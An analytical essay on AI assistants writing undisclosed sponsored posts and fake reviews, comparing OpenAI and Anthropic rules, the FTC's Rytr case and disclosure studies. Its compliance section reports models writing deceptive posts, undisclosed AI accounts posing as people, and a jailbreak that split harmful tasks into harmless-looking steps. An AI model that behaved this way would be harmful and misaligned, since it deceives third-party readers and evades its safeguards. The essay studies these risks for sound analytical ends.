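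Anthropic replaced this policy in September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) summarises some of the changes, which concern cyberattacks, political content, law enforcement and high-risk uses. It mentions no change to the rules on fake reviews or personas. It clarifies that the high-risk requirements apply when consumers see a model's output, as in request 5, and not when one business supplies another. Anthropic also published a help article with examples of what customers may not do with agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as posting online.

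Anthropic's rules on political content moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's approach. Anthropic had prohibited all lobbying and campaign content, but users complained that this blocked legitimate research and political writing. The company then narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. This brought its political rules closer to the rules for commerce, which allow persuasion but not deception.

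### The policies and the five requests

The table compares OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy with Anthropic's June 2024 policy. "General words" means that a broad term such as "deceive" covers the request but the policy does not name the practice.

| Request | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gifted product | Not clearly covered; depends on whether an unintended omission counts as deceit | Not clearly covered, for the same reason |
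| 2. Hidden payment | General words: "manipulate or deceive people" | General words: "deceptive or misleading digital content" |
| 3. Employee as customer | General words: "deceit" | Named: "fake personas" |
| 4. Invented reviews | General words; named only for merchants in ChatGPT's shopping features | Named: "fake reviews" |
| 5. Automated posting | Allowed unless the posts are deceptive or spam | Same, with human review if the posts count as high-risk media content |

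Neither policy requires customers to disclose a material connection. Customers have to infer that duty from the ban on deception. The inference is weakest in request 1, where the user is least likely to know of the duty.

### Why the model needs separate guidelines

A usage policy applies to everything a customer does with a model's output, but the assistant sees only the conversation. When the influencer asks for a caption, the assistant can't check whether she will later turn on the paid-partnership label. It also can't tell whether a request for fake reviews comes from a seller or from a researcher like Meng.

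The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, leaves some policy violations, such as spamming, mainly to system-level enforcement because they depend on what people later do with the text. For example, a cheerful post about a café becomes spam when someone publishes it on five hundred forums. A monitoring system with access to a whole account's activity can detect this more easily than a model handling one request.

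The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command with five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

1. Root rules come from the Model Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI, which can change them for a particular product or group of users.
3. Developer instructions come from the operator.
4. User instructions come from the person in the conversation. Some of the Model Spec's own defaults also have this level, and a user or operator can override them explicitly.
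5. Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and context alone can override them.

The October 2025 edition sets a default that the assistant should not mislead third parties, but explicit instructions can override it. In request 1, the influencer asks for a caption that is "short and warm" and says nothing about hiding the gift. She has not explicitly told the assistant to mislead anyone, so the default still applies and gives the assistant a reason to raise disclosure. In request 2, she writes "leave out that they paid me", which is an explicit instruction that overrides the default.

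So the default is strongest in request 1, where there may be no intent to deceive. It gives way in the other three requests, because the user in request 2 clearly intends to deceive, the employee in request 3 explicitly asks for the customer's voice, and the café owner in request 4 asks for invented people. If the assistant refuses any of the four requests, the reason has to come from a higher rule.

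One candidate is the law, since OpenAI describes root rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could "violate laws". Invented reviews break both American and British rules once a business publishes them. The rules on the hidden payment in request 2 differ more between the two countries, and the user may not have said where she lives. It is also unclear how far a model takes part in a violation by writing text that breaks the law only when someone posts it.

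The other rule that might apply is one of the Model Spec's "red lines", which cover every use of OpenAI's models. In it, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Request 5 could cross this line if the firm's posts hide who pays for them, and so might inventing twenty customers. A single caption by an influencer with a modest following is hard to call scaled. It is arguably targeted, since the brand chose her for her audience, but the word more naturally describes messages tailored to particular people.

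### Pasted briefs and silent operators

The request to hide a sponsorship often comes from the brand. Suppose the influencer asks for a caption and pastes in the brand's brief, which includes the line "do not mention sponsorship". Under OpenAI's chain of command, the assistant should ignore instructions in quoted text unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. If she pasted the brief only as background, that line does not override the default against misleading third parties. If she writes "follow this brief exactly", the line counts as her own instruction.

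In request 5, the operator's instructions outrank those of any user, and there may be no user. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside another company's application can't know whether a separate end user exists or what that person sees. The marketing firm can write "post as a regular customer" once, and the instruction applies to every post the product makes. The assistant may not know that the posts go straight to the public.

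OpenAI gives operators broad latitude partly because it expects businesses that impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose them to competitors. Competition can protect users who dislike an operator's product, but it does much less to protect the marketing firm's readers, who are not its customers and can't switch to another firm. If disguised posts sell more serum, the firm may even win business from competitors by writing them.

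OpenAI's chain of command ranks OpenAI, operators and users but gives third-party readers no authority, so these readers cannot instruct the assistant to tell them about a payment. Their protection depends on the rules OpenAI writes for them and on whether operators and users can override those rules.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a model that follows instructions within limits, even when some people disagree with the result. This argument is persuasive for an essay on a controversial subject, where a refusal would put the company's opinion in place of the user's. It is weaker for disguised promotion. A reader who learns about the payment can still form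 her own opinion of the serum, and many countries already have disclosure rules, so the company would not have to invent a moral standard.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the August changes, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do. The notes also mention a few other small changes without describing them.

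The October revision was larger. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty here means the model is truthful about what it knows and does. A caption in the influencer's voice does not state what the model knows, so this value may not settle whether the caption should mention the gift.

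Two of the other values, minimizing harm and care, apply more directly. Newsroom America says minimizing harm includes the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and a caption without a disclosure can foreseeably lead followers to give paid praise too much weight. Care means paying attention to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Disclosing gifts is a professional norm in influencer marketing, so the new wording gives an assistant another reason to mention disclosure in request 1.

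In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October edition with the older text and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles. If the rule against misleading third parties is still one of those principles, the influencer in request 2 can still override it.

Some of the changes thezvi noticed could matter in borderline cases. The description of root rules now places more weight on preventing violations of applicable law, which strengthens the case for refusing to invent reviews. OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level. The rule tells agents to limit unintended or irreversible results of their actions, and a marketing firm can now override it by explicit instruction, although according to thezvi's AI model the move made little practical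 difference.

The new edition also discusses what a model should do when a user might think differently after learning more. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI uses the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point out consequences the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually choose as a decision they have already made. By the same reasoning, if the influencer doesn't know that a free serum counts as a material connection, the assistant should tell her and let her decide what to post. However, the passage is about the user's own interests and doesn't address those of her followers if she decides to hide the gift.

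### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution, its guidelines for its model Claude, addresses the same problem by distinguishing sincere from performative assertions. In a sincere assertion, Claude states in its own voice that something is true. An assertion is performative when both Claude and the user understand that it does not express Claude's own view, as in a persuasive essay or a character's lines in a play. The constitution's honesty standards cover only sincere assertions.

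The serum caption is performative between Claude and the influencer. She doesn't think Claude has mornings, so Claude isn't being dishonest when it writes "my mornings have a new favourite step". But her followers read the caption as her sincere opinion, which she asserts when she posts it, so they can still be deceived.

The constitution therefore treats the caption mainly as a question of harm to third parties. Claude is supposed to consider people outside the conversation as well as the person it is helping. This allows a more graded response than a default that a user can switch off. If the user tells Claude to hide the payment, Claude should still consider the followers' interest, and it now knows that the user wants them misinformed. A request for texts from twenty invented customers is more serious still, because it involves more texts and has no apparent honest use.

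thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution's approach makes an assistant's behaviour harder to predict. An operator can look up whether its instruction outranks a default, but has no rule to consult for how much weight a virtuous assistant will give to a modest number of followers and a mildly misleading caption. Two reasonable judges could disagree about request 2, and the same model might handle similar versions of it differently.

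### How developers enforce the rules

Both companies enforce their usage policies against the customer. OpenAI monitors its services and can remove a customer's access or impose other penalties, which the customer can appeal. It also gives operators moderation tools for their own products. In 2023 Anthropic listed warnings, changes to the safety settings of a customer's product, and suspension as possible responses to violations. By 2024 Anthropic could slow down, suspend or close an account, and had a Trust and Safety team to detect violations.

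Detection should work best against repeated misuse, because an account that asks for invented reviews every week leaves a pattern. The café owner's request also reveals its purpose in a single message. He might use several accounts to avoid notice, but Anthropic treated that as a violation in itself, along with returning under a new account after a ban. The influencer's caption leaves almost no evidence of a violation, because the developer can see that she mentioned a gift and received a caption, but not whether she disclosed the gift when she posted.

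The marketing firm falls between these cases. Its account shows a large volume of promotional text, as an honest advertising agency's would. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know where the posts appear and whether readers can see who paid for them. The developer may be able to tell from the firm's instructions if the firm asks the model to pose as customers. If the firm only omits any mention of payment, the developer would have to look at the published posts.

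Banning an account also comes too late for people who have already read the reviews. A ban can stop the café owner from producing more with the same service, but the twenty he has posted remain until the review site removes them. Only the model's response can prevent the text from being written, so it matters how closely models follow their guidelines.

### How closely models follow the guidelines

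OpenAI has published figures on how well its own models comply with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of these models with 596 short conversations on 225 points in the Spec. They and their colleagues wrote the prompts with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher checked each prompt. Each prompt came with a short description of what would count as compliance.

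Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median and counted an answer as compliant only if that median was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Even the best of these models failed about one test in nine. The newer models did better than GPT-4o, though Guo and Wolfe point out that some improvement was to be expected because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The model that did the grading also got the highest score. Humans labelled sample answers to check the grading instructions, which reduces the risk that the grader favoured answers like its own but doesn't rule it out.

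The percentages are weak evidence about disguised promotion. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points, fewer than three per point on average, so probably only a handful involve misleading a third party. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often each situation arises. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and don't try to trick the model, so the test doesn't cover a user who rewords her request until the assistant stops raising disclosure.

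A compliant answer may also leave readers uninformed. In one of the published examples, an operator has told a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku. When a user asks for three, the compliant answer is one, because the operator's instruction ranks higher. The same logic applies to the influencer's explicit instruction to hide a payment. If it overrides the default against misleading third parties and no higher rule forbids the caption, a model that writes the caption without a disclosure complies with the Model Spec. A perfect score would then show that the model followed the chain of command, even though her followers would still not know about the payment.

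These results date from March 2026, before the October edition. When OpenAI released that edition, it acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The published test also leaves out agents, which Guo and Wolfe say OpenAI evaluates internally, so it gives no figure for a product that writes promotion and posts it by itself.

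## Writing the content and saying nothing about disclosure

An assistant that writes promotional text without mentioning disclosure leaves that decision to the user, as most writing tools do. A word processor doesn't ask whether a reviewer got the product free, and few people would want it to. But an assistant composes the text itself, so it has to act on what the user tells it, including any mention of a gift, a fee or a job.

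### Arguments for saying nothing

The influencer in request 1 posts the caption under her own name, and her followers take it as her opinion. She and the brand have the legal duty to disclose the gift, and she decides what to post. On this view, the assistant's job ends with the draft, and how she uses it is up to her.

This is a reasonable account of request 1, although an advertising agency involved in the post may be liable too. It doesn't fit request 4, because the café owner publishes the reviews under the names of diners who don't exist. The assistant therefore has no speaker to leave the decision to.

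The influencer may also plan to switch on the platform's paid-partnership label, and then a reminder would waste her time. But research on sponsored content suggests that many people never add one. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026), a paper on detecting advertising in video transcripts, cites a 2018 finding that only about 10% of affiliate content (which earns its creator a commission when viewers buy) on YouTube and Pinterest carried any disclosure. It also cites a 2020 estimate that 17.7% of the studied influencers' posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored. Both figures are old and neither describes people who use AI assistants, but they make it risky to assume that she will add the label.

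In request 2, "Don't make it look like an ad" leaves little room for a label. A label wouldn't fix the employee's post in request 3, because it would contradict her claim to be a customer. The argument is stronger in request 5, where the marketing firm's software could add a label to every post automatically. The assistant would have to learn that from the firm's instructions.

Another defence is that the assistant rarely knows whether a seller has paid for the review. Someone who asks for help reviewing a pair of headphones has probably just bought them. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* notes that some non-native English speakers use AI to get the wording of their reviews right. Asking all of these people whether a seller had paid them would insult many honest customers and catch few paid reviewers, because they could lie.

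That is a good reason to stay silent when nothing in the conversation points to a material connection. It doesn't apply to the first four test requests, because in each the user states the connection or makes it obvious. The assistant still doesn't know what the influencer in request 1 will do with her caption, but it knows the serum was a gift.

### The ghostwriter comparison

People have long put their names to words that someone else wrote. A speechwriter drafts a minister's speech in the first person, and a copywriter may write a shopkeeper's letter to customers. Audiences generally accept this because the person who signs the text takes responsibility for it. *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*, a commentary from the advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, similarly argues that a writing assistant is in itself no more a tool for deception than "a good editor".

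The comparison to ghostwriting justifies writing the serum caption in the influencer's voice. It doesn't settle whether the caption should mention that the brand gave her the serum. Her followers may not care who wrote the caption, but they have reason to care about the gift, because omitting it hides who benefits from the caption.

A ghostwriter also needs a client who can truthfully adopt the text. The employee in request 3 could adopt a warm recommendation written for her as an employee, but not one that presents her as a customer who switched last year. The café owner's diners don't exist, so they can't adopt the text written for them. Automated accounts can also post as invented people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses comments that undisclosed AI accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Unknown researchers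 ran the accounts as an experiment and stopped after an ethical backlash. In more than two-thirds of the comments, the accounts assumed an identity or targeted the reader's, and in nearly all of them they claimed some kind of authority.

The comparison with human ghostwriters assumes that an assistant would refuse jobs about as often as they do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. According to the working paper of the same title, machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A brand that wants to hide a payment may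 therefore meet less resistance from an assistant than from a freelance copywriter.

### Whether advice is patronising

A professional influencer who posts about three gifted products a week doesn't need an assistant to explain how to disclose gifts. If every caption comes with the same reminder, she will learn to skip it and may feel that the assistant suspects her of something. This is the best reason for saying nothing about disclosure in request 1, and it becomes decisive if she writes, "I'll switch on the paid-partnership label when I post," because the label will tell her followers about the gift.

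If she hasn't said anything of the kind, the assistant can't tell whether she is a professional or a beginner who got her first free serum last week. A sentence about disclosure would only briefly irritate a professional, but without it a beginner may break a rule she has never heard of.

In request 2, silent compliance spares the user a reminder that could sound like a lecture, since she has already made her choice. But it also means agreeing to hide the payment, and the assistant can avoid lecturing her without doing that. The concern about lecturing doesn't apply to request 5, where nobody reads the assistant's remarks.

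### The FTC's case against Rytr

American regulators have argued over whether a company that supplies writing shares responsibility for what its customers do with it. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service with settings for 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blogs and story plots. One setting, "Testimonial & Review", had existed since April 2021. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the user picked a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "critical" and a level of creativity, typed some keywords, and got up to three reviews at a time. Unlimited output cost $29 a month.

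The FTC objected above all to details that the user had not supplied. When someone entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review written as if by a dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. For a roof inspection, it produced one written as if by a roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC argued that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them.

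Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, more than 1,200 a day.

The FTC charged Rytr on two grounds, both under Section 5 of the FTC Act. One was that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The retailers who bought the clothing knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had equipped the retailers to deceive shoppers.

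The other charge was unfairness. To prove it, the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The agency argued that readers couldn't tell Rytr's reviews from real ones, that honest competitors would lose sales, and that the tool had little or no legitimate use.

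Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned the company for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating customer reviews or testimonials. That definition would not have covered an all-purpose assistant that would write a review on request but that nobody marketed for that purpose.

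The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC during the public consultation that fake reviews persist because violators, and platforms that tolerate or facilitate the abuse, face too few consequences. The law firm Kelley Drye was less enthusiastic in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

### The dissents and the reversal

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the FTC's theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since someone could write a false review with any of them. A customer could use Rytr to draft a review, remove whatever was wrong and post an honest version. Ferguson accepted that a company may be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if it knows,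 or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use the product to break the law. He also thought that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatened free speech.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, put more weight on the user's control. Users chose the tone, whether a review would be favourable, and whether to post it. She thought even a wrong detail could be useful, because someone who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her own dog has been shedding more, and say so in her review.

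Both commissioners stressed that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr, which was a serious gap in a case about harm to readers. But honest customers drafting their own reviews don't account for tens of thousands of reviews of replica handbags in one month. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them.

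A year later the dissenters' view prevailed. Ferguson had become chairman, and the White House had told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December 2025 that the agency had set the Rytr order aside. Rytr consented, and the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the facts in the agency's own complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5.

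The FTC listed three situations in which a toolmaker may still be responsible under the means-and-instrumentalities theory: when it supplies deceptive marketing material to sellers who use it on consumers, when it supplies something inherently deceptive, and when it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The FTC found none of these in the complaint against Rytr.

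An assistant's developer might have more trouble with the third situation than Rytr did. Rytr's form asked for keywords, and a subscriber who typed "roof damage repair" might have been a real customer. But the café owner in request 4 tells the assistant outright that he wants twenty customers invented. It is unclear whether a company "knows" what a customer typed to its model if no employee read it, or whether text the model composes counts as marketing material supplied by the developer. No court ruled on either point, because Rytr settled in 2024 and the FTC undid the settlement in 2025. A future commission could change the FTC's position again.

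### Knowledge and contribution

The legal dispute also offers a way to think about the assistant's moral position. A person who helps with someone else's wrong can be complicit, or partly responsible for it. Under the American tort rule that Ferguson quotes, the helper must know that the other person's conduct breaches a duty and must give "substantial assistance or encouragement". Federal criminal law is stricter and requires a specific intent to aid the crime.

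The knowledge condition separates requests 1 and 2. In request 1 the assistant knows about the gift but doesn't know whether the user will disclose it. In request 2 it knows about both the payment and the plan to hide it. It can't write the caption without using that knowledge, because it has to decide which phrases would reveal the payment.

How much the assistant contributes also matters. In request 1 it supplies some pleasant sentences, and her followers would be just as misinformed if she had written them herself. In request 4 it creates the disguise by giving each invented diner a convincing voice. Meng and colleagues had ChatGPT do similar work for their experiment, telling it to write reviews with touches of memory or nostalgia that would suggest genuine use of the product. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written social media posts, points out that the opinions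 in an astroturfing campaign need not be false, because the deception lies in the fake crowd. The assistant would create such a crowd by writing all twenty reviews in request 4.

### Whether it would happen anyway

Someone who defends saying nothing about disclosure could reply that the assistant makes no difference, because the influencer can write two sentences about a serum without help and the café owner can try another tool. How many users would go elsewhere matters mainly when deciding whether to refuse.

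Even if all of them would, the reply has limits. A driver who takes burglars to a house has taken part in the burglary, even though they could have called another driver and he may not have made it any more likely. People who judge responsibility only by consequences will find this less persuasive, and they can discount the assistant's share by the chance that the harm would have happened anyway. If there is a 90% chance that the owner would have got equally good reviews elsewhere, the assistant has added only a tenth of the expected harm.

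In request 1, though, the fact that other tools can write captions doesn't address the objection. The objection is that the assistant said nothing about disclosing the gifted serum, not that it should have refused to write the caption. What matters is whether the influencer would have disclosed the gift if the assistant had brought it up, and she might well have if she didn't know the rule.

Another risk is that nobody takes the blame. The experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if they delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. The evidence is tentative and comes from a stylised setting. If it holds for promotion, a brand could lose less goodwill over a deceptive post by saying that the AI wrote it, even though the brand chose what to ask for.

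### One model, millions of requests

A copywriter who doesn't mention a gift affects one post, but developers who train a model not to mention disclosure are in effect setting a policy, because the same choice applies to everyone who sends a similar request.

Suppose a million people send request 1 in a year, of whom 300,000 already plan to disclose, 500,000 don't know they should, and 200,000 know but would rather not. If the assistant says nothing about disclosure, 700,000 posts go out without one. If a single sentence about the rule persuaded half of those who didn't know it, 250,000 of those posts would carry a disclosure, and the 300,000 people who already planned to disclose would read a sentence they didn't need. These numbers are invented, and if many more of the users were professionals, saying nothing could be better. But a developer can estimate the real numbers, which a copywriter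 with one client can't do.

At scale, a developer also knows that some users will leave out a disclosure, even though it can't tell which ones. Ferguson didn't doubt that some people use AI for fraud, but he thought this general knowledge shouldn't make a company liable for what a particular customer does. That is a sensible limit on punishment, but a developer deciding how its model should behave isn't punishing anyone, and it can reasonably plan for the share of users who won't disclose.

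Mistakes also scale, so a model that wrongly treats every enthusiastic review as paid promotion will bother millions of honest customers. This is a reason for the assistant to mention disclosure only when the user has said something that suggests promotion, such as "a brand sent me this".

### How often current models comply

No published test seems to measure how often current models write a caption that hides a payment, or how often they mention disclosure when a user refers to a gift. Rates for commercial fake reviews are missing too. Meng and colleagues had ChatGPT write such reviews but didn't measure how often models refuse. The closest evidence comes from tests of other kinds of deception.

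*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which ten models had to write posts supporting fabricated claims. The researchers counted anything short of an explicit refusal as compliance, including half-hearted posts. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models will write fallacious arguments on request, with five attempts at each combination of claim and prompt. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports on simulated conversations in which someone tries to manipulate public opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 250 harmful tasks on realistic copies of websites, including a forum and a shop.

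| Test | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, October 2026 | Posts supporting fabricated claims | Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 refused 3 of 540 (0.6%); eight others, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused none |
| *DeflectBench*, August 2026 | Fallacious arguments | GPT-5.5 refused all five attempts in 48.4% of cases and none in 44.1%; Grok 4.3 refused none in 99.8% |
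| Anthropic, April 2026 | Political influence operations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 94% |
| Tur and colleagues, March 2025 | Harmful tasks on websites | GPT-4o completed 34.7% |

Compliance rates vary too much for one figure to represent all kinds of deception. Claude models almost always wrote the fabricated posts in the simulation, but other Claude versions usually behaved as Anthropic wanted in its political tests. In those tests, Anthropic tested its own models against its own rules on elections, a subject it pays special attention to. A skincare caption looks far more ordinary than an influence operation, so silent compliance is probably more common for request 1 than the political test results suggest.

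Models from different companies also differ on the same task. Modi (2026) tested six chatbots and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every request for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models on academic fraud. All of them could be misused, but the Claude versions resisted most when users asked repeatedly. If one assistant refuses a café owner's request, another may accept it.

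Agents matter most for request 5. Anthropic also tested whether its models would plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Tur and colleagues found a simpler way to get an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to do tasks it had refused. They split each task into harmless-looking steps, such as opening a forum and clicking a button, and could then lead the model through all of them. A marketing firm's product might divide its work like that for ordinary technical reasons, with one call to the model to write the text and another to publish it.

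Most of these tests also count refusals, which would miss much of the difference between the four responses to disguised promotion. An assistant that writes the serum caption hasn't refused, whether it recommends disclosure or says nothing about it. *DeflectBench* is closer to a useful design because it records labelled text and soft refusals separately from clean compliance. A test of hidden sponsorship could send models the same caption request with no mention of a gift, with a gift, and with an instruction to hide the gift, then record which of the four responses each model gave.

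### What silence can cost the user

The influencer who didn't know that a free serum requires disclosure may be happy with her quick, clean caption until a follower asks whether the brand sent her the serum. She is unlikely to be fined, but she may lose her followers' trust, which is also what brands pay her for.

The café owner risks more. If a court counted each of his twenty reviews as a separate violation of the FTC's Consumer Review Rule, the maximum penalty would exceed $1 million. A small café would be very unlikely to face a penalty close to that. Still, he might have dropped the idea if the assistant had told him that posting reviews from invented customers is illegal.

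The end of the Rytr order does not protect such users. If regulators leave the toolmaker alone, they will pursue the person who posts the review. JD Supra's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets the decision as a shift in focus from the technology that can produce fake reviews to the conduct of publishing them. Ferguson wrote that the law should punish people who lie with AI just as it would if they had used quill and parchment.

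Users can also lose access to the assistant. Anthropic said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* that careful human review accompanies suspensions. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, scams and fraud. A café owner who orders new reviews every week could reasonably complain that the assistant wrote every batch without objection and that he learned of the rule only when the company closed his account.

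The marketing firm in request 5 has the most to lose from a suspension, because the posts for all its clients depend on one model. The firm is also the hardest user to warn, because if the assistant added a note about disclosure to every post, the firm's software would either discard the note or publish it with the advertisement.

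## Writing the content and advising the user to disclose

In request 1, an assistant that advises disclosure writes the serum caption and adds a sentence or two below it telling the influencer that her followers should hear about the gift. She can still use the caption as she likes.

### A useful note and a generic warning

The note under the caption could read:

> Since the brand gave you the serum, you normally need to say so in the post itself. You could open with "Ad - gifted by [brand]". Disclosing it also protects you if a follower asks or someone complains.

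Another assistant might write:

> Sponsored content may be subject to advertising regulations in your jurisdiction. Your posts should comply with applicable laws and platform guidelines.

The second version is accurate but hardly helps. An influencer who doesn't know that a free serum counts as sponsorship won't learn it from the word "sponsored", because nobody paid her. She came to the assistant to save time, but she would still have to find out which regulations apply, whether they cover gifts and what to write.

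People who advise brands on influencers have reached a similar view. BBB National Programs' *Lessons from NAD on Influencer Marketing and Consumer Trust*, from an American advertising self-regulator, tells brands to make the rules easy for creators to know, not just refer creators to the FTC's guides. Net Influencer's *UK influencer disclosure failures remain widespread as regulators prepare new AI rules* describes a guide that recommends specifying the label's exact wording and position in every contract and approving only content that includes the label. An assistant can supply the wording, though it can't make approval depend on the label.

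The disclosure wording an assistant suggests has to be right. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's advertising self-regulator, considers "gifted" inadequate by itself and recommends putting "Ad" first (*Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*, 2025). If an assistant suggested only "gifted", a British influencer could break the rule while believing she had followed it.

The word "normally" matters too, because the rules on gifts differ between countries. In France, a creator who receives a product with no expectations attached and then decides to post about it is probably not engaged in commercial influence, according to the Ministère de l'Économie's *Guide influence commerciale*. The ministry still recommends that she tell her audience about the gift. A note saying "you are legally required to disclose this" could be wrong for her.

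The assistant might also address the fear that a label will put followers off. ASA's *Public want influencer ads to be clearly labelled, new research shows* cites the Influencer Marketing Trade Body's finding that labelling ads doesn't reduce engagement. Two French members of parliament similarly concluded, in a report to their government published by Vie publique (2026), that disclosure slightly lowers trust in influencers but apparently not the intention to buy. The assistant still shouldn't promise that a label will have no downside, because the trade body has an interest in its finding and careful readers should give paid praise less weight.

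The note works best directly under the caption but clearly separate from it. If it comes after five alternative captions and a list of hashtags, the influencer may never reach it. If it runs on from the caption, she may paste it into Instagram by mistake.

### How many influencers disclose

Advice to disclose changes what followers see only if the user wasn't already going to disclose, reads the advice and follows it. Suppose that, of the users who wouldn't otherwise disclose, half don't know the rule, half of those read the advice, and half of those who read it follow it. Only one in eight of the users who wouldn't otherwise disclose would then do so. Nobody knows the real proportions, but there is some evidence about each step.

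The best-known figures come from a check of posts by 576 influencers that the European Commission and consumer authorities in 24 countries published in February 2024. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely disclose commercial content* reports that nearly all (97%) posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. Some 38% didn't use the platforms' own labels and instead used words such as "collaboration" or a simple thank-you to the brand. The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

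National studies have found very different disclosure rates. *Across Platforms and Languages* (2024) examined Dutch influencers on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. The ASA monitored British accounts in 2024, then returned to travel, one of the worst sectors, in *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, published French results for the first half of 2025 in *Monitoring Influencer Content at Scale Thanks to the Integration of New AI Methods* (2025).

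| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICPEN, February 2024 | 576 influencers in Europe | 20% systematically disclosed |
| *Across Platforms and Languages*, July 2024 | Dutch affiliate marketing | At most about 10% disclosed |
| ASA, May 2025 | 769 likely ads from randomly chosen British accounts | 57% adequately disclosed |
| GALA, December 2025 | French influencers' posts | 84% compliant |
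| ASA, May 2026 | 276 British travel ads | 20% adequately disclosed |

The Commission counted people and the ASA counted posts, so an influencer who labelled nine ads out of ten could fail the first test and do well on the second. The method of detection also affects the results. ARPP, the French advertising self-regulator, reports in its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) that the share of breaches it detected rose from 5% to 23% in a year. ARPP attributes the rise to a change in its software, not to worse behaviour by influencers. The software had begun to analyse sound and images, and it found promotions that a search for written keywords had missed.

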